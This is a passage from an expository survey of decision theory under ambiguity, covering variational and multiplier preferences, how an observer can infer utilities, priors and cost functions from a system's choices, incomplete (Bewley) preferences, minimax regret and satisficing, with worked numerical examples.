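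- *Weak certainty independence.* For all acts *f* and *g*, all constant acts *x* and *y*, and every α strictly between 0 and 1: if α*f* + (1 − α)*x* ≿ α*g* + (1 − α)*x*, then α*f* + (1 − α)*y* ≿ α*g* + (1 − α)*y*.

Here the constant act changes from *x* to *y* while the proportion α stays fixed. In *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014) write certainty independence in the same form, but let α change too.

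Suppose an urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. A bettor can try for a prize by betting that the next ball is black or by spinning a wheel with a 45 per cent chance of winning. When the prize is worth 0.1 utils (units on the bettor's utility scale), they choose the urn. When it is worth 10 utils, they choose the wheel. Curved utility for money can't explain the switch, since both options lead to the same two outcomes and an expected-utility maximizer would take the better chance at every stake. A maxmin bettor wouldn't switch either, because they would compare 0.45 with the lowest probability of black in their set, and neither number depends on the stake.

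Weak certainty independence permits the switch, but still forbids one when the prize stays the same and the bettor receives 5 extra utils whatever happens.

### The representation

A preference relation satisfies weak order, continuity, monotonicity, non-degeneracy, uncertainty aversion and weak certainty independence if and only if there are a non-constant utility function *u* and a cost function *c* such that the system ranks acts by

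*V*(*f*) = min over all priors *p* of [ E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + *c*(*p*) ],

where E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] is the expected utility of *f* under *p*. The cost *c*(*p*) is never negative, may be infinite, and is zero for at least one prior. The function is also convex and lower semicontinuous, which means that the cost of a limit of priors is no higher than the limit of their costs.

We can picture the formula as a game in which an opponent picks the prior that leaves the bettor worst off, after compensating the bettor by *c*(*p*) for using prior *p*. If *c* is 0 on a closed, convex set *C* of priors and infinite elsewhere, the opponent can use any prior in *C* without compensation and no others, and the formula is maxmin expected utility. If *C* contains only one prior, the formula is subjective expected utility.

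The proof follows the one for the maxmin rule until the step that relied on scaling. Again let *I*(*a*) be the value of an act whose utilities in each state form the list *a*. Suppose an act *g* and a constant act *y* are equally good once we mix each, in the same proportion, with a lottery of utility 0. By weak certainty independence, the mixtures stay equally good if we replace that lottery with any other. So adding a number to every entry of *a* still raises *I*(*a*) by that number, but *I*(λ*a*) need not equal λ*I*(*a*).

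Together with uncertainty aversion, this makes *I* concave, meaning that a mixture of two profiles is worth at least the same mixture of their values. As in the maxmin proof, each profile *b* then yields a prior *p* with

*p*·*a* − *I*(*a*) ≥ *p*·*b* − *I*(*b*) for every *a*.

In that proof, scaling forced the right-hand side to zero. Now it can be negative, and the cost of *p* is *I*(*b*) − *p*·*b*.

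Only this last part depends on uncertainty aversion. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, studies systems that satisfy the other axioms but may welcome some ambiguous bets. For these systems, *I* is still unique once we fix *u*, but representing it requires a family of cost functions. The system values an act at the highest value that any cost function in the family gives it.

### Inferring the cost from choices

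Rearranging the inequality gives a formula for the cost of any prior in terms of choices:

*c*\*(*p*) = sup over all acts *f* of [ *u*(*x_f*) − E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] ],

where *x_f* is a constant act that the system finds exactly as good as *f*, and "sup" is the least upper bound. Every act that the observer measures puts a floor under the cost of every prior. For example, suppose the system values an act at 0.4 and its expected utility under *p* is only 0.1. Then *p* must cost at least 0.3, since otherwise the minimum in the representation would be lower than 0.4. As the observer measures more acts, the floors rise towards *c*\*.

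Given *u*, *c*\* is the only cost function that fits the choices if utility is unbounded, and the smallest one that fits if utility is bounded. In the bounded case, the formula can't produce a number larger than the range of utility, so no choice can show that a prior's cost is infinite. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a largest cost function, *d*\*, also exists, and that every convex, lower semicontinuous function between *c*\* and *d*\* gives the same choices.

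The gap can be wide even for an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Say there are two states, the system gives each a probability of 1/2, and all available utilities lie between 0 and 1. For a prior that gives the first state probability *p*, a bet paying 1 util in one of the two states attains the supremum, so *c*\*(*p*) = |*p* − 1/2|. But *d*\*, which is infinite everywhere except at 1/2, fits the system's choices equally well.

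Now someone offers a prize worth 3 utils if the first state is true. With *d*\* as its cost function, the system would value this bet at 1.5. If the cost function is |*p* − 1/2| instead, the worst case is the prior that gives the first state probability zero, and the bet is worth 0.5. An observer who had seen any number of smaller bets could not tell which value to expect. Real observers only offer prizes within some range, so they always face this problem to some extent.

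Even when utility is bounded, all the candidate cost functions agree at any prior that could by itself justify the system's choices around some act, as long as the act's outcomes are neither the best nor the worst available. The choices also determine a set of relevant priors. A preference for *f* over *g* is unambiguous if it still holds after both acts are mixed with any third act, in any proportion. The relevant priors form the unique closed, convex set for which *f* is unambiguously preferred to *g* exactly when every prior in the set gives *f* at least as high an expected utility as *g*. The minimum in the representation can always be taken over this set alone. In the two-state example, 1/2 is the only relevant prior, so the other priors don't affect the system's choices, even though |*p* − 1/2| is finite at each of them.

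The cost also depends on the unit of utility. If we replace *u* by *au* + *b*, we must replace *c* by *ac*, because costs are measured in utility. A cost of 2 is therefore large or small only relative to the differences in utility between outcomes, and we can't compare the costs of two systems without a way to compare their utilities. A maxmin prior set doesn't have this problem, because its costs are all 0 or infinity and multiplying them by *a* doesn't change them.

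### Multiplier preferences

A general cost function assigns a separate number to every prior, which is a lot to estimate. The most widely used special case has just one free number besides the reference prior. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced it in 2001 for decision-makers who have a model of the economy but don't fully trust it. The cost is

*c*(*p*) = θ·*R*(*p*‖*q*), with *R*(*p*‖*q*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) · log[ *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) ].

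Here *q* is the reference prior, or best guess, and *R* is relative entropy, a measure of how far *p* is from *q*. A high θ means that the system trusts *q*, and as θ goes to infinity the rule becomes expected utility under *q*. As θ goes to 0, the system looks only at the worst outcome that *q* allows. Calculus gives the minimum explicitly:

*V*(*f*) = −θ · log E*_q*[ exp(−*u*(*f*)/θ) ].

The worst prior is *q* reweighted by exp(−*u*/θ), which moves probability towards the states where the act does badly.

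Maccheroni and colleagues doubted that any meaningful axioms could single out such a specific formula. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (journal version 2011), found that three of Savage's axioms do it. A variational preference is a multiplier preference if and only if it satisfies these:

- *P2, the sure-thing principle.* If two acts give the same outcomes outside an event, their ranking doesn't depend on what those outcomes are.
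- *P4.* Which of two events the system would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- *P6.* If *f* ≻ *g*, we can divide the states into finitely many events so small that changing either act to any given lottery on one of them leaves the preference in place.

The prior *q* is then unique, and θ is unique once we fix the unit of utility.

Axioms for expected utility characterize multiplier preferences, which depart from expected utility, because a multiplier preference obeys expected utility on lotteries and also on acts that deliver plain prizes. The departure arises because it is more averse to uncertainty about the state than to a known chance.

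P2 also restricts which of Ellsberg's bettors the rule can describe. The usual choices in the 90-ball urn violate P2, because the ranking of red and black changes when yellow also pays. If the state is the colour of the ball, the multiplier value of a bet depends only on *q*'s probability of winning, so the rule, like expected utility, can't produce those choices. An observer can avoid this problem by treating the composition of the urn as the state and the draw as a lottery. The bets on red and on "black or yellow" are then constant acts, and a multiplier preference with a symmetric *q* ranks them above the alternatives. So whether a bettor's choices fit the rule depends partly on what the observer treats as a state and what as a lottery.

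### Distrust or curved utility

Without lotteries, choices cannot reveal θ. Strzalecki shows this with two people who choose between acts that pay sums of money. One dislikes risk but trusts the prior completely, with *u*(*x*) = −exp(−*x*) and θ = ∞. The other is indifferent to risk but distrusts the prior, with *u*(*x*) = *x* and θ = 1. By the formula for *V*, both rank acts by the expected value of −exp(−*x*) under *q*, so they make the same choices.

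This problem arises for any expected-utility maximizer whose utility function *v* is bounded above. If we shift *v* so that it is always negative, then for any finite θ, the utility function *u* = −θ·log(−*v*) together with that θ gives a multiplier representation of the same choices. Strzalecki points out that this matters for policy, because economists have used θ to estimate how much people would gain from removing model uncertainty, and the estimate depends on which of the equivalent representations they pick.

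We can tell the two people apart by using a bet with known chances. We offer each person a bet that pays 1 unit of money with *q*-probability 1/2, and the same bet on a fair wheel, and ask what sure payment would be just as good as each bet.

| | Bet on the unknown event | Bet on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes risk, trusts *q* | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Indifferent to risk, distrusts *q* | 0.38 | 0.50 |

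An observer can infer the curvature of utility from bets on the wheel, and then infer θ from the difference between the two bets. Strzalecki suggests using Ellsberg's urns in this way, with the known urn as the wheel. The method assumes that the person's reference prior for the unknown urn is an even split, but the observer can check this by asking whether the person minds which colour they bet on.

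Strzalecki also proves a version that doesn't need a lottery as the benchmark. It has two sources of uncertainty, neither with given probabilities, and the system is more cautious about one than the other. The observer can then measure distrust of one source relative to the other, but any distrust that applies equally to both would still look like curved utility.

### A test that scales the stakes

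Multiplier and maxmin preferences can agree about one bet, so an observer needs to vary the stakes to tell them apart. Consider a bet that pays *t* utils if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, where the reference prior gives the event probability 1/2 and θ = 1. Its value under multiplier preferences is −log[(1 + exp(−*t*))/2]. The table gives the value per util of prize for the multiplier rule and three others. The last column is for a mixed rule that applies the same entropy cost but excludes any prior that gives the event a probability below 0.3 or above 0.7.

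| Prize | Expected utility | Maxmin, lowest probability 0.38 | Multiplier | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 utils | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 util | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 10 utils | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

With a prize of 1 util, three of the four rules give almost the same answer, but they differ in the other two rows. The maxmin ratio stays constant because the same prior is worst at every stake. Under the multiplier rule, a larger prize leads the opponent to choose a more damaging prior despite its higher cost. The probability of winning under that prior is about 0.475 for the smallest prize, 0.27 for the middle one and less than 1 in 20,000 for the largest. The opponent can reduce it to zero at a cost of log 2, or about 0.69 utils, so this bettor will never value the bet above that amount, however large the prize. Such a limit is strange for a bet whose best-guess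 odds are even, and it is a reason to doubt that a θ estimated from small stakes would predict choices about large ones.

An observer can set the stakes without knowing what money is worth to the bettor. The observer uses a single prize, worth 10 utils, and offers three bets that give a 1 per cent chance of the prize, a 10 per cent chance, or the prize itself if the event happens. The multiplier bettor would find these bets as good as wheels that give the prize with chances of 0.49, 3.8 and 6.9 per cent. For the maxmin bettor, the chances would be 0.38, 3.8 and 38 per cent. If the observer called this prize 1 util instead of 10, the estimate of θ would change from 1 to 0.1, but the predictions would not change.

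The test works for other cost functions too. Because *I* is concave, the value per util can't rise as stakes grow, so observing a rise would rule out every variational preference. At very small stakes, only priors with zero cost matter, and the value per util approaches the lowest probability that any of them gives the event. At very large stakes, it approaches the lowest probability among all priors with finite cost. For the mixed rule, these limits are 0.5 and 0.3.

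All of this assumes that the bettor maximises expected utility when the chances are known, including chances as small as 1 per cent. Allais's example is a reason to be wary of this assumption when the bettor is a person. When the bettor is a program, the observer can test it using only lotteries.

### When a sure gain changes the ranking

The experiment by König-Kersting and colleagues suggests that the requirement variational preferences keep may also be too strong. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido in which many people became less averse to ambiguity as they became better off. Xue (2019) weakens the requirement so that a sure gain can make a system more tolerant of uncertainty but never less tolerant.

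In 2011, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Luigi Montrucchio dropped the requirement altogether. Their uncertainty-averse preferences satisfy independence only for mixtures of constant acts, along with the usual conditions and uncertainty aversion. Cerreia-Vioglio (2011), in *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, gives the representation as

*V*(*f*) = min over all priors *p* of *G*( E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)], *p* ).

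The function *G* takes an expected utility and the prior that produced it, and returns a score. It never falls when the expected utility rises, it is quasiconvex, and its lowest value over all priors, for an expected utility of *t*, is *t*. Variational preferences are the case *G*(*t*, *p*) = *t* + *c*(*p*), in which the cost of a prior doesn't depend on the expected utility. When utility is unbounded in both directions, the utility function *u* is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and *G* is unique given *u*.

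One rule outside the variational class divides expected utility under each prior by the degree of confidence in that prior, instead of adding a cost, and takes the minimum. Suppose utilities are never negative. A bettor has full confidence in a probability of 1/2 and confidence of 0.8 in probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. Confidence changes linearly between these points and is zero outside them. A bet that pays 1 util is then worth 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31. If the bettor already has 10 utils for certain, the probability 1/2 gives 10.5, while 1/4 gives 10.25/0.8, or about 12.8. The minimum is now 10.5, so the same bet adds 0.5 utils and the bettor acts like an expected-utility maximizer. The stake-scaling test would not detect this, since doubling every utility doubles the value. An observer would have to hold the bet fixed and add sure gains.

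Ozbek uses that idea to measure a system's event weights. In this model a system has a separate set of weights for each utility level, and applies to each act the weights for the level at which it values that act. The weights needn't add up like probabilities. To find the weight of an event *A* at level *v*, the observer looks for a gain *a* and a loss *b* such that the system is indifferent between *v* for certain and an act that gives *v* + *a* if *A* happens and *v* − *b* if it doesn't. The weight is *b*/(*a* + *b*). If a system at level 0.3 needs a gain of 0.2 to make up for a loss of 0.1, the weight is 1/3. If it needs a gain of only 0.1 to make up for the same loss at level 0.6, the weight there is 1/2.

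Given Ozbek's axioms, the full preference relation determines all these weights uniquely. The weights are the same at every level if and only if adding a sure amount to an act always raises its value by that amount. If the system also likes hedges at every level, each set of weights corresponds to a set of priors, and the maxmin rule applies with a set of priors that varies from level to level. A finite experiment measures the weights only at the levels it tests, so predicting choices at other levels requires an assumption about how the weights vary.

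### Doubting a whole set of models

A system can be unsure which of several models is correct, and it can also suspect that none of them is. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) calls the first concern ambiguity and the second misspecification. He builds on a 2026 axiomatization by Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci that covers both. The system has a set *Q* of models it can defend, and it penalizes other priors by their distance from those models.

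In the most cautious version with an entropy penalty, the cost of a prior is θ times its relative entropy from the nearest model in *Q*. This is still a variational preference, so an observer can separate the two concerns by varying the stakes. If *Q* is closed and convex, its members are exactly the priors with zero cost, and they determine choices when the stakes are very small. The observer can then infer θ from choices at larger stakes. For example, if the models put the chance of an event between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on it is worth 0.4 utils per util of prize when the prize is tiny, and less per util as the prize grows. If the system trusted its set of models completely, this ratio would stay at 0.4.

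In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) apply these ideas to statisticians who choose an estimator while doubting their model of the data. Adding certainty independence to the general axioms gives a set of allowed distributions with no further penalty. Adding the sure-thing principle instead, with some supporting conditions, gives an entropy penalty. They add axioms for the mixed rule from the table. In their example, two teams run a trial and the statistician trusts only one of them. With a set of allowed distributions and no penalty, the statistician would have to treat it as equally plausible that the second team followed the protocol and that it made up its data. Adding an entropy penalty lets the statistician take the possibility of made-up data less seriously.

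Their axiom for the mixed rule refers to two other preferences, which the statistician would have if they cared only about the set or only about the penalty. Nobody can observe these directly. But the mixed rule is itself variational, and if losses can be arbitrarily large, its cost function is unique. We can then recover both the set and the penalty from the statistician's actual choices, because the cost is infinite outside the set and proportional to relative entropy inside it.

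A system might instead average over its models. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, studies a rule with two entropy penalties, λ for doubt about each model and ξ for doubt about the weights on the models. The system first uses λ to calculate the act's multiplier value under each model. It then uses ξ and its weights on the models to combine these values with the same exponential formula.

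If λ = ξ, the two steps reduce to one multiplier preference whose reference prior is the weighted average of the models. We can then infer only this average and the common penalty from the system's choices. Two systems with quite different models will therefore behave identically if their models have the same weighted average.

If λ and ξ differ, an observer can identify both by comparing acts on which the models agree with acts on which they don't. In Hashidate's example, an investor gives equal weight to two forecasts. One puts the chances of a boom, a normal year and a crash at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the other at 20, 30 and 50. Let λ = 1 and ξ = 3. The forecasts agree about the chance of a normal year, so the value of a claim that pays 1 util in a normal year depends only on λ, and an observer who fitted a single penalty to that value would get exactly 1. For a claim that pays 1 util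 in a boom, the fitted penalty would be about 1.06. The difference is small because only about a tenth of the uncertainty about a boom comes from the disagreement between the forecasts, and the rest is present within each one. Raising ξ from 1 to 3 increases the value of the boom claim only from 0.250 to 0.255 utils, so to tell λ and ξ apart the observer would need very precise measurements or forecasts that disagree much more.

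## Systems that do not rank everything: incomplete preferences, regret and satisficing

The maxmin and variational rules give each act a score, so they rank every pair of acts, and adding a third option never changes that ranking. Some stable rules lack one or both of these properties. A system might leave some pairs unranked, change its ranking of two acts when a third appears, or stop searching at the first acceptable option. An observer can still learn something about such a system's utility and beliefs, but often needs evidence other than plain choices between two acts.

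### Ranking acts only when every prior agrees

In 1986, Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, removed the assumption of completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's framework. A system of Bewley's kind has a utility *u* and a prior set *C*, and it ranks one act above another only if all the priors agree:

*f* ≿ *g* if and only if E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] ≥ E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] for every prior *p* in *C*.

The bettor at Ellsberg's urn has priors that all give red a probability of 1/3 but give black probabilities ranging from 1/6 to 1/2. The bet on red is better under some of these priors and the bet on black is better under others, so the bettor doesn't rank the two bets under the unanimity rule. The bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" are unranked for the same reason. As Hill points out, the unanimity rule satisfies the sure-thing principle but violates completeness, while the maxmin rule does the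 reverse.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, characterize the rule with monotonicity, non-degeneracy, a form of continuity and three further axioms:

- *Preorder.* Every act is at least as good as itself, and the ranking is transitive.
- *Certainty completeness.* The system can rank any two constant acts.
- *Independence.* This is the same axiom as in expected utility.

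A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if it follows the unanimity rule for some non-constant *u* and some non-empty, closed, convex prior set. The prior set is unique, and *u* is unique up to its zero point and unit. An observer can therefore identify as much as under the maxmin rule, provided they know which pairs the system leaves unranked.

For example, the observer could compare the bet on black with wheels that offer various chances of the same prize. The bettor ranks the bet above any wheel with a chance below 1/6 and below any wheel with a chance above 1/2, but doesn't rank it against wheels with chances in between. The lowest and highest probabilities the bettor gives black are therefore 1/6 and 1/2.

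Bewley connected the gap to choices by assuming inertia, meaning that the system keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. If the bettor holds a ticket for a 30 per cent wheel, they won't swap it for the bet on black, and if they hold the bet, they won't swap it for the ticket. An observer who saw only one refusal and didn't know about the inertia would mistake it for a preference.

### Completing the ranking with caution

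A system that has to act needs some way to choose between options it can't rank. Gilboa and colleagues model this with two rankings, connected by two axioms. The first, ≿\*, contains the preferences that a decision-maker could justify to any reasonable person, and it follows the unanimity rule. The second, ≿, is complete and governs the actual choices.

- *Consistency.* If *f* ≿\* *g*, then *f* ≿ *g*.
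- *Caution.* If *f* is a constant act and *g* ≿\* *f* does not hold, then *f* ≿ *g*.

Together with certainty independence and the basic conditions on ≿, these axioms imply that the choices follow the maxmin rule with the same utility and the same prior set as ≿\*. To see why, suppose that an act's lowest expected utility over the prior set is 0.4. Under every prior, the act is at least as good as any lottery worth less than 0.4, so by Consistency the system ranks the act at least as high. Under at least one prior, the act is worse than any lottery worth more than 0.4, so by Caution the system ranks the lottery at least as high. The act must therefore be worth 0.4. Uncertainty aversion follows from the other axioms and doesn't have to be assumed.

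If both axioms hold, an observer can recover the justified ranking from the choices, because that ranking consists of the system's unambiguous preferences, the ones that don't change when both acts are mixed with any third act. But Caution is a strong assumption, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an act has utility 1 in every state except one, where its utility is slightly below zero, and the system considers every prior possible. Caution then requires the system to choose a sure utility of 0 over this act.

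Without Caution, the set of priors that represents the maxmin choices may be only part of the set that represents ≿\*. The system could settle every unranked pair by picking one prior from the set for ≿\* and maximizing expected utility under it. Its choices would then satisfy all the expected-utility axioms, and an observer could not tell from them that the system had ever been undecided.

### Tolerating small losses

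Under the unanimity rule, a single prior can block a ranking, however small the loss it predicts. Faro (2014), in *Variational Bewley Preferences*, relaxes this by giving each prior a cost *c*(*p*):

*f* ≿ *g* if and only if E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + *c*(*p*) ≥ E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] for every prior *p*.

A central banker, for example, might consult several economists, each with a different prior. The cost attached to an economist's prior is the largest loss, by that economist's estimate, that the banker will accept when switching from *g* to *f*. The banker ignores an economist whose prior has an infinite cost and gives a full veto to one whose prior has a cost of zero.

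Faro requires transitivity only when one of the two comparisons holds state by state. In place of independence, the axioms require that if *f* ≿ *g* and *h* ≿ *k*, then a mixture of *f* and *h* is at least as good as the same mixture of *g* and *k*. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the cost function is unique given *u*:

*c*(*p*) = sup over all pairs with *f* ≿ *g* of ( E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] − E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] ).

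As with variational preferences, each observation puts a floor under the costs, and the cost function is no longer unique if utility is bounded.

These systems can violate transitivity. In an example of Faro's, there are two states, and the system accepts an expected loss of up to (*p* − 1/2)² under a prior that gives the first state probability *p*. It prefers the act with utilities (1, 0) to (1/4, 1/4), and (1/4, 1/4) to (0, 3/8), but can't rank (1, 0) against (0, 3/8). If the second state is certain, the system accepts a loss of up to 1/4. The first two preferences involve losses of 1/4 and 1/8, but choosing (1, 0) over (0, 3/8) would mean a loss of 3/8.

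Tolerating losses can even make a system's strict preferences cyclic. Suppose a system tolerates a loss of up to 10 utils under any prior over which of four horses will win. Four bets each pay 100, 90, 80 or 70 utils depending on the winner, with the payoffs shifted by one horse from each bet to the next. Each later bet pays 30 more than the previous one on one horse and 10 less on the other three, so the system strictly prefers the later bet. The first bet differs from the last in the same way, so the system also strictly prefers the first to the last.

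Faro also proves that adding either transitivity or full independence to the axioms gives Bewley's rule, with every cost equal to zero or infinity. Adding completeness instead gives subjective expected utility, which is transitive, so an intransitive system of this class must leave some pairs unranked.

### When the utility is also a set

Under Bewley's rule, all indecision comes from beliefs, because certainty completeness requires the system to rank any two lotteries. But a traveller might know the exact odds and still be unable to rank Bangkok against an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff. In 1962, Robert Aumann modelled this kind of indecision with known probabilities and a set of utility functions that must all agree before the system prefers one lottery to another.

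Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, axiomatize a version with one subjective prior and many utilities. They also show that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness holds exactly when preferences fit either this model or Bewley's. A system that meets these conditions is indecisive in its beliefs or its tastes, but not both.

If a system has both a set of utilities and a set of probabilities, knowing the range of each is not enough to infer its rankings. Suppose a traveller assigns Cardiff utility 1, Amsterdam 0, and Bangkok either 0.3 or 0.7, and assigns rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.6. An observer could learn the utilities from choices between lotteries over the cities, and the probabilities from bets on rain. But the traveller's rankings also depend on which utility goes with which probability. The table gives the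 lowest and highest expected utilities of two acts that deliver Bangkok in one kind of weather and Amsterdam in the other.

| Probability of rain, utility of Bangkok | Bangkok if it rains | Bangkok if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.7) | 0.12 to 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| (0.4, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| All four combinations | 0.12 to 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.42 |

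The observer can tell these travellers apart by comparing both acts with wheels for Cardiff. But even a full set of comparisons doesn't determine a unique set of pairs. Averaging the two evaluations in the first row gives a new evaluation in which rain has probability 0.5 and Bangkok is worth 0.54 in the rain but 0.46 in dry weather. Adding this evaluation to the set never changes a unanimous verdict, so the observer can rule it out only by assuming that a city's value doesn't depend on the weather.

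*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) provides some evidence about which kind of indecision is more common in people. Participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and could skip a comparison if they didn't know which gamble they preferred. To discourage guessing, Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, and paid them according to what the estimate predicted for a question they never saw.

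In the main sample, 39 per cent of people skipped at least one comparison for this reason, though they skipped only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Of those unsure of the probability of a verb, 43 per cent reported some indecision, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. The share was also about the same for an event with a known probability. Most of the indecision therefore seems to come from tastes, at least for simple gambles over money, and Bewley's model would wrongly attribute it to a set of priors.

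### Indecision or indifference

Most observers can't give a system the option of not choosing. If its preferences are complete, choosing *x* over *y* reveals that *x* is at least as good, but Danan notes in *Dissertation Abstract* that this inference fails if the system may be indecisive. An indecisive system might pick *x* on one occasion and *y* on the next, as might an indifferent one.

A small improvement can distinguish indifference from an incomplete preference. Suppose someone sometimes picks a concert over a play and sometimes the reverse. We then add £5 to the play, and they always choose the play with £5 over the play alone. If they were indifferent between the concert and the play, they should now always choose the play with £5 over the concert. If they still sometimes choose the concert, they can't have been indifferent between it and both versions of the play.

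*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) builds a theory of choice on this distinction by relaxing the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under the original axiom, an option *x* on a menu must be among the acceptable choices if the system has ever chosen *x* when one of the menu's acceptable choices was available. The relaxed axiom requires this only if, for each of the menu's acceptable choices, the system has at some point chosen *x* when that choice was available. The person choosing between the concert and the play can satisfy the relaxed axiom but not the original one.

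Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, apply the idea to repeated choices. They treat a system as indifferent between two options only if neither is strictly better and both compare the same way with every other option. At most one preference relation with this property can then explain which options the system sometimes chooses from each menu. But *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that the property places no extra restriction on choices. If the concert and the play are the only options, the method classifies the system as indifferent between them by default, because there is no third option to separate them.

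A system can pass the small-improvement test for indecision without having several priors or utilities. Someone who can't notice differences smaller than 1 util would also pass if the play were worth 0 utils, the concert 0.7, and the play plus £5 were worth 1.2. An observer can check by repeating the test on lotteries with known odds. A system that is indecisive only in its beliefs won't pass there, while one that can't notice small differences still will.

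Random errors are a further problem. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of someone who picks *x* over *y* 99 per cent of the time. An occasional mistake is a more natural explanation for the choices of *y* than indifference, but their criterion for indifference depends only on whether each option is ever chosen, so it would allow *x* and *y* to be equally good. Under this criterion, a system that picks every available option with positive probability looks indifferent between all of them.

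Forcing a choice can also make the data less consistent. When Nielsen and Rigotti removed the option to skip or to report indifference, violations of transitivity became much more common, and incompleteness and indifference explained about a third of them. 95 per cent of participants made at least one forced choice that contradicted a strict preference they had reported when they were free to skip.

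Another approach is to let people choose several options at once. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, offered 138 people menus of gift cards. Anyone who chose the whole menu could receive any item from it at random, so including an inferior one was risky. About 72 per cent of participants came close to maximizing a complete preference, and 83 per cent of those were indifferent between at least two options. The payments give a utility maximizer a reason to report indifference truthfully, but an indecisive person might also choose the whole menu.

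### Minimax regret depends on the menu

Under Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, a system chooses the act whose largest regret across all states is smallest. The regret of an act in a state is the utility of the best available act in that state minus the act's own utility. The table shows how adding an act *h* changes the choice between *f* and *g*.

| Act | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Largest regret without *h* | Largest regret with *h* |
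|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 6 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| *g* | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| *h* | −3 | 9 | – | 9 |

Without *h*, the system chooses *f*. Adding *h* raises the best utility available in state 2 from 4 to 9, which increases the regret of both *f* and *g* in that state by 5. This raises the largest regret of *f* to 9, but the largest regret of *g* is still 6, in state 1, so the system now chooses *g*.

No score that depends only on the act can produce both choices. Incomplete preferences can't produce them either, because under Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom, if a system picks *g* when *f* is available, *g* must also be an acceptable choice when *f* and *g* are the only options.

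The choice of *g* is also odd because a half-and-half mixture of *f* and *h* has utilities of 1.5 and 4.5, which is better than *g* in both states. If the system can randomize, it chooses this mixture, whose largest regret is 4.5. Anyone inferring an objective from these choices therefore needs to know whether mixtures are available. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) covers choices from menus that include such mixtures, along with several other versions of the rule.

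One version of minimax regret uses a set of priors and minimizes the largest expected regret over them. With a single prior, an act's expected regret is the expected utility of choosing the best act in every state, minus the act's own expected utility. The first term is the same for every act in the menu, so the system maximizes expected utility, and adding an option never reverses a choice between two others, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stoye uses this connection to define ambiguity behaviourally, as a violation of that property.

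Adding an option that isn't strictly best in any state leaves the existing options' regrets unchanged, so it can't cause a reversal. Independence also holds in a modified form. Mixing every act in a menu with the same act, in the same proportion, multiplies all the regrets by the same number and doesn't change the choice. A test of this form of independence has to mix every act in the menu and add no other options.

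Pairwise choices between bets on Ellsberg's urn would mislead an observer about a bettor of this kind. Suppose again that red has probability 1/3 and black anything from 1/6 to 1/2. If only the bets on red and black are available, the largest expected regret is 1/2 for red and 1/3 for black, so the bettor chooses black. If the bet on yellow is also available, one of the three bets wins whichever colour is drawn. The largest expected regret is then 2/3 for red and 5/6 for black and for yellow, so the bettor switches to red.

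We can use such menu effects to recover the range of probabilities for black. We offer the bet against black alongside a wheel and vary the wheel's chance of winning until the bettor switches to it. With only these two options, the bettor switches at 0.625. If we add the bet on black, they switch at 0.5. In the larger menu, the regret of the bet against black is the probability of black, so the highest probability of black is 0.5. In the smaller menu, the bettor is indifferent when 0.625 times the highest probability of black equals 0.375 times the highest probability of not-black. The highest probability of not-black is therefore 5/6, and the lowest probability of black is 1/6. An expected-utility maximizer would switch at the same point in both menus.

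In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) give each prior a weight, so that regret under a less credible prior counts for less.

### Satisficing and the order of search

Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for stopping at an option that is good enough. A satisficer examines options one at a time and takes the first whose value reaches a threshold. We also have to specify what it does if none reaches the threshold, such as taking the last option it examined.

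Suppose someone is choosing among four flats, A, B, C and D, and finds only B and D acceptable. They view the available flats in alphabetical order and take the first acceptable one, so they take B if it is available, and D if B is not. If only A and C are available, they view both and settle for C. Their choices from every possible menu match those of someone with the complete, transitive ranking B, D, C, A, from best to worst.

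An observer who assumed the person was maximizing would therefore find a perfect fit and draw the wrong conclusion. If the person views the flats in reverse order, their choices fit the ranking D, B, A, C. Only the ranking of B and D above A and C stays the same. Any utility function that puts B and D above the threshold and A and C below it explains the choices, so the order within each class comes from how the person searches and is no evidence of what they value.

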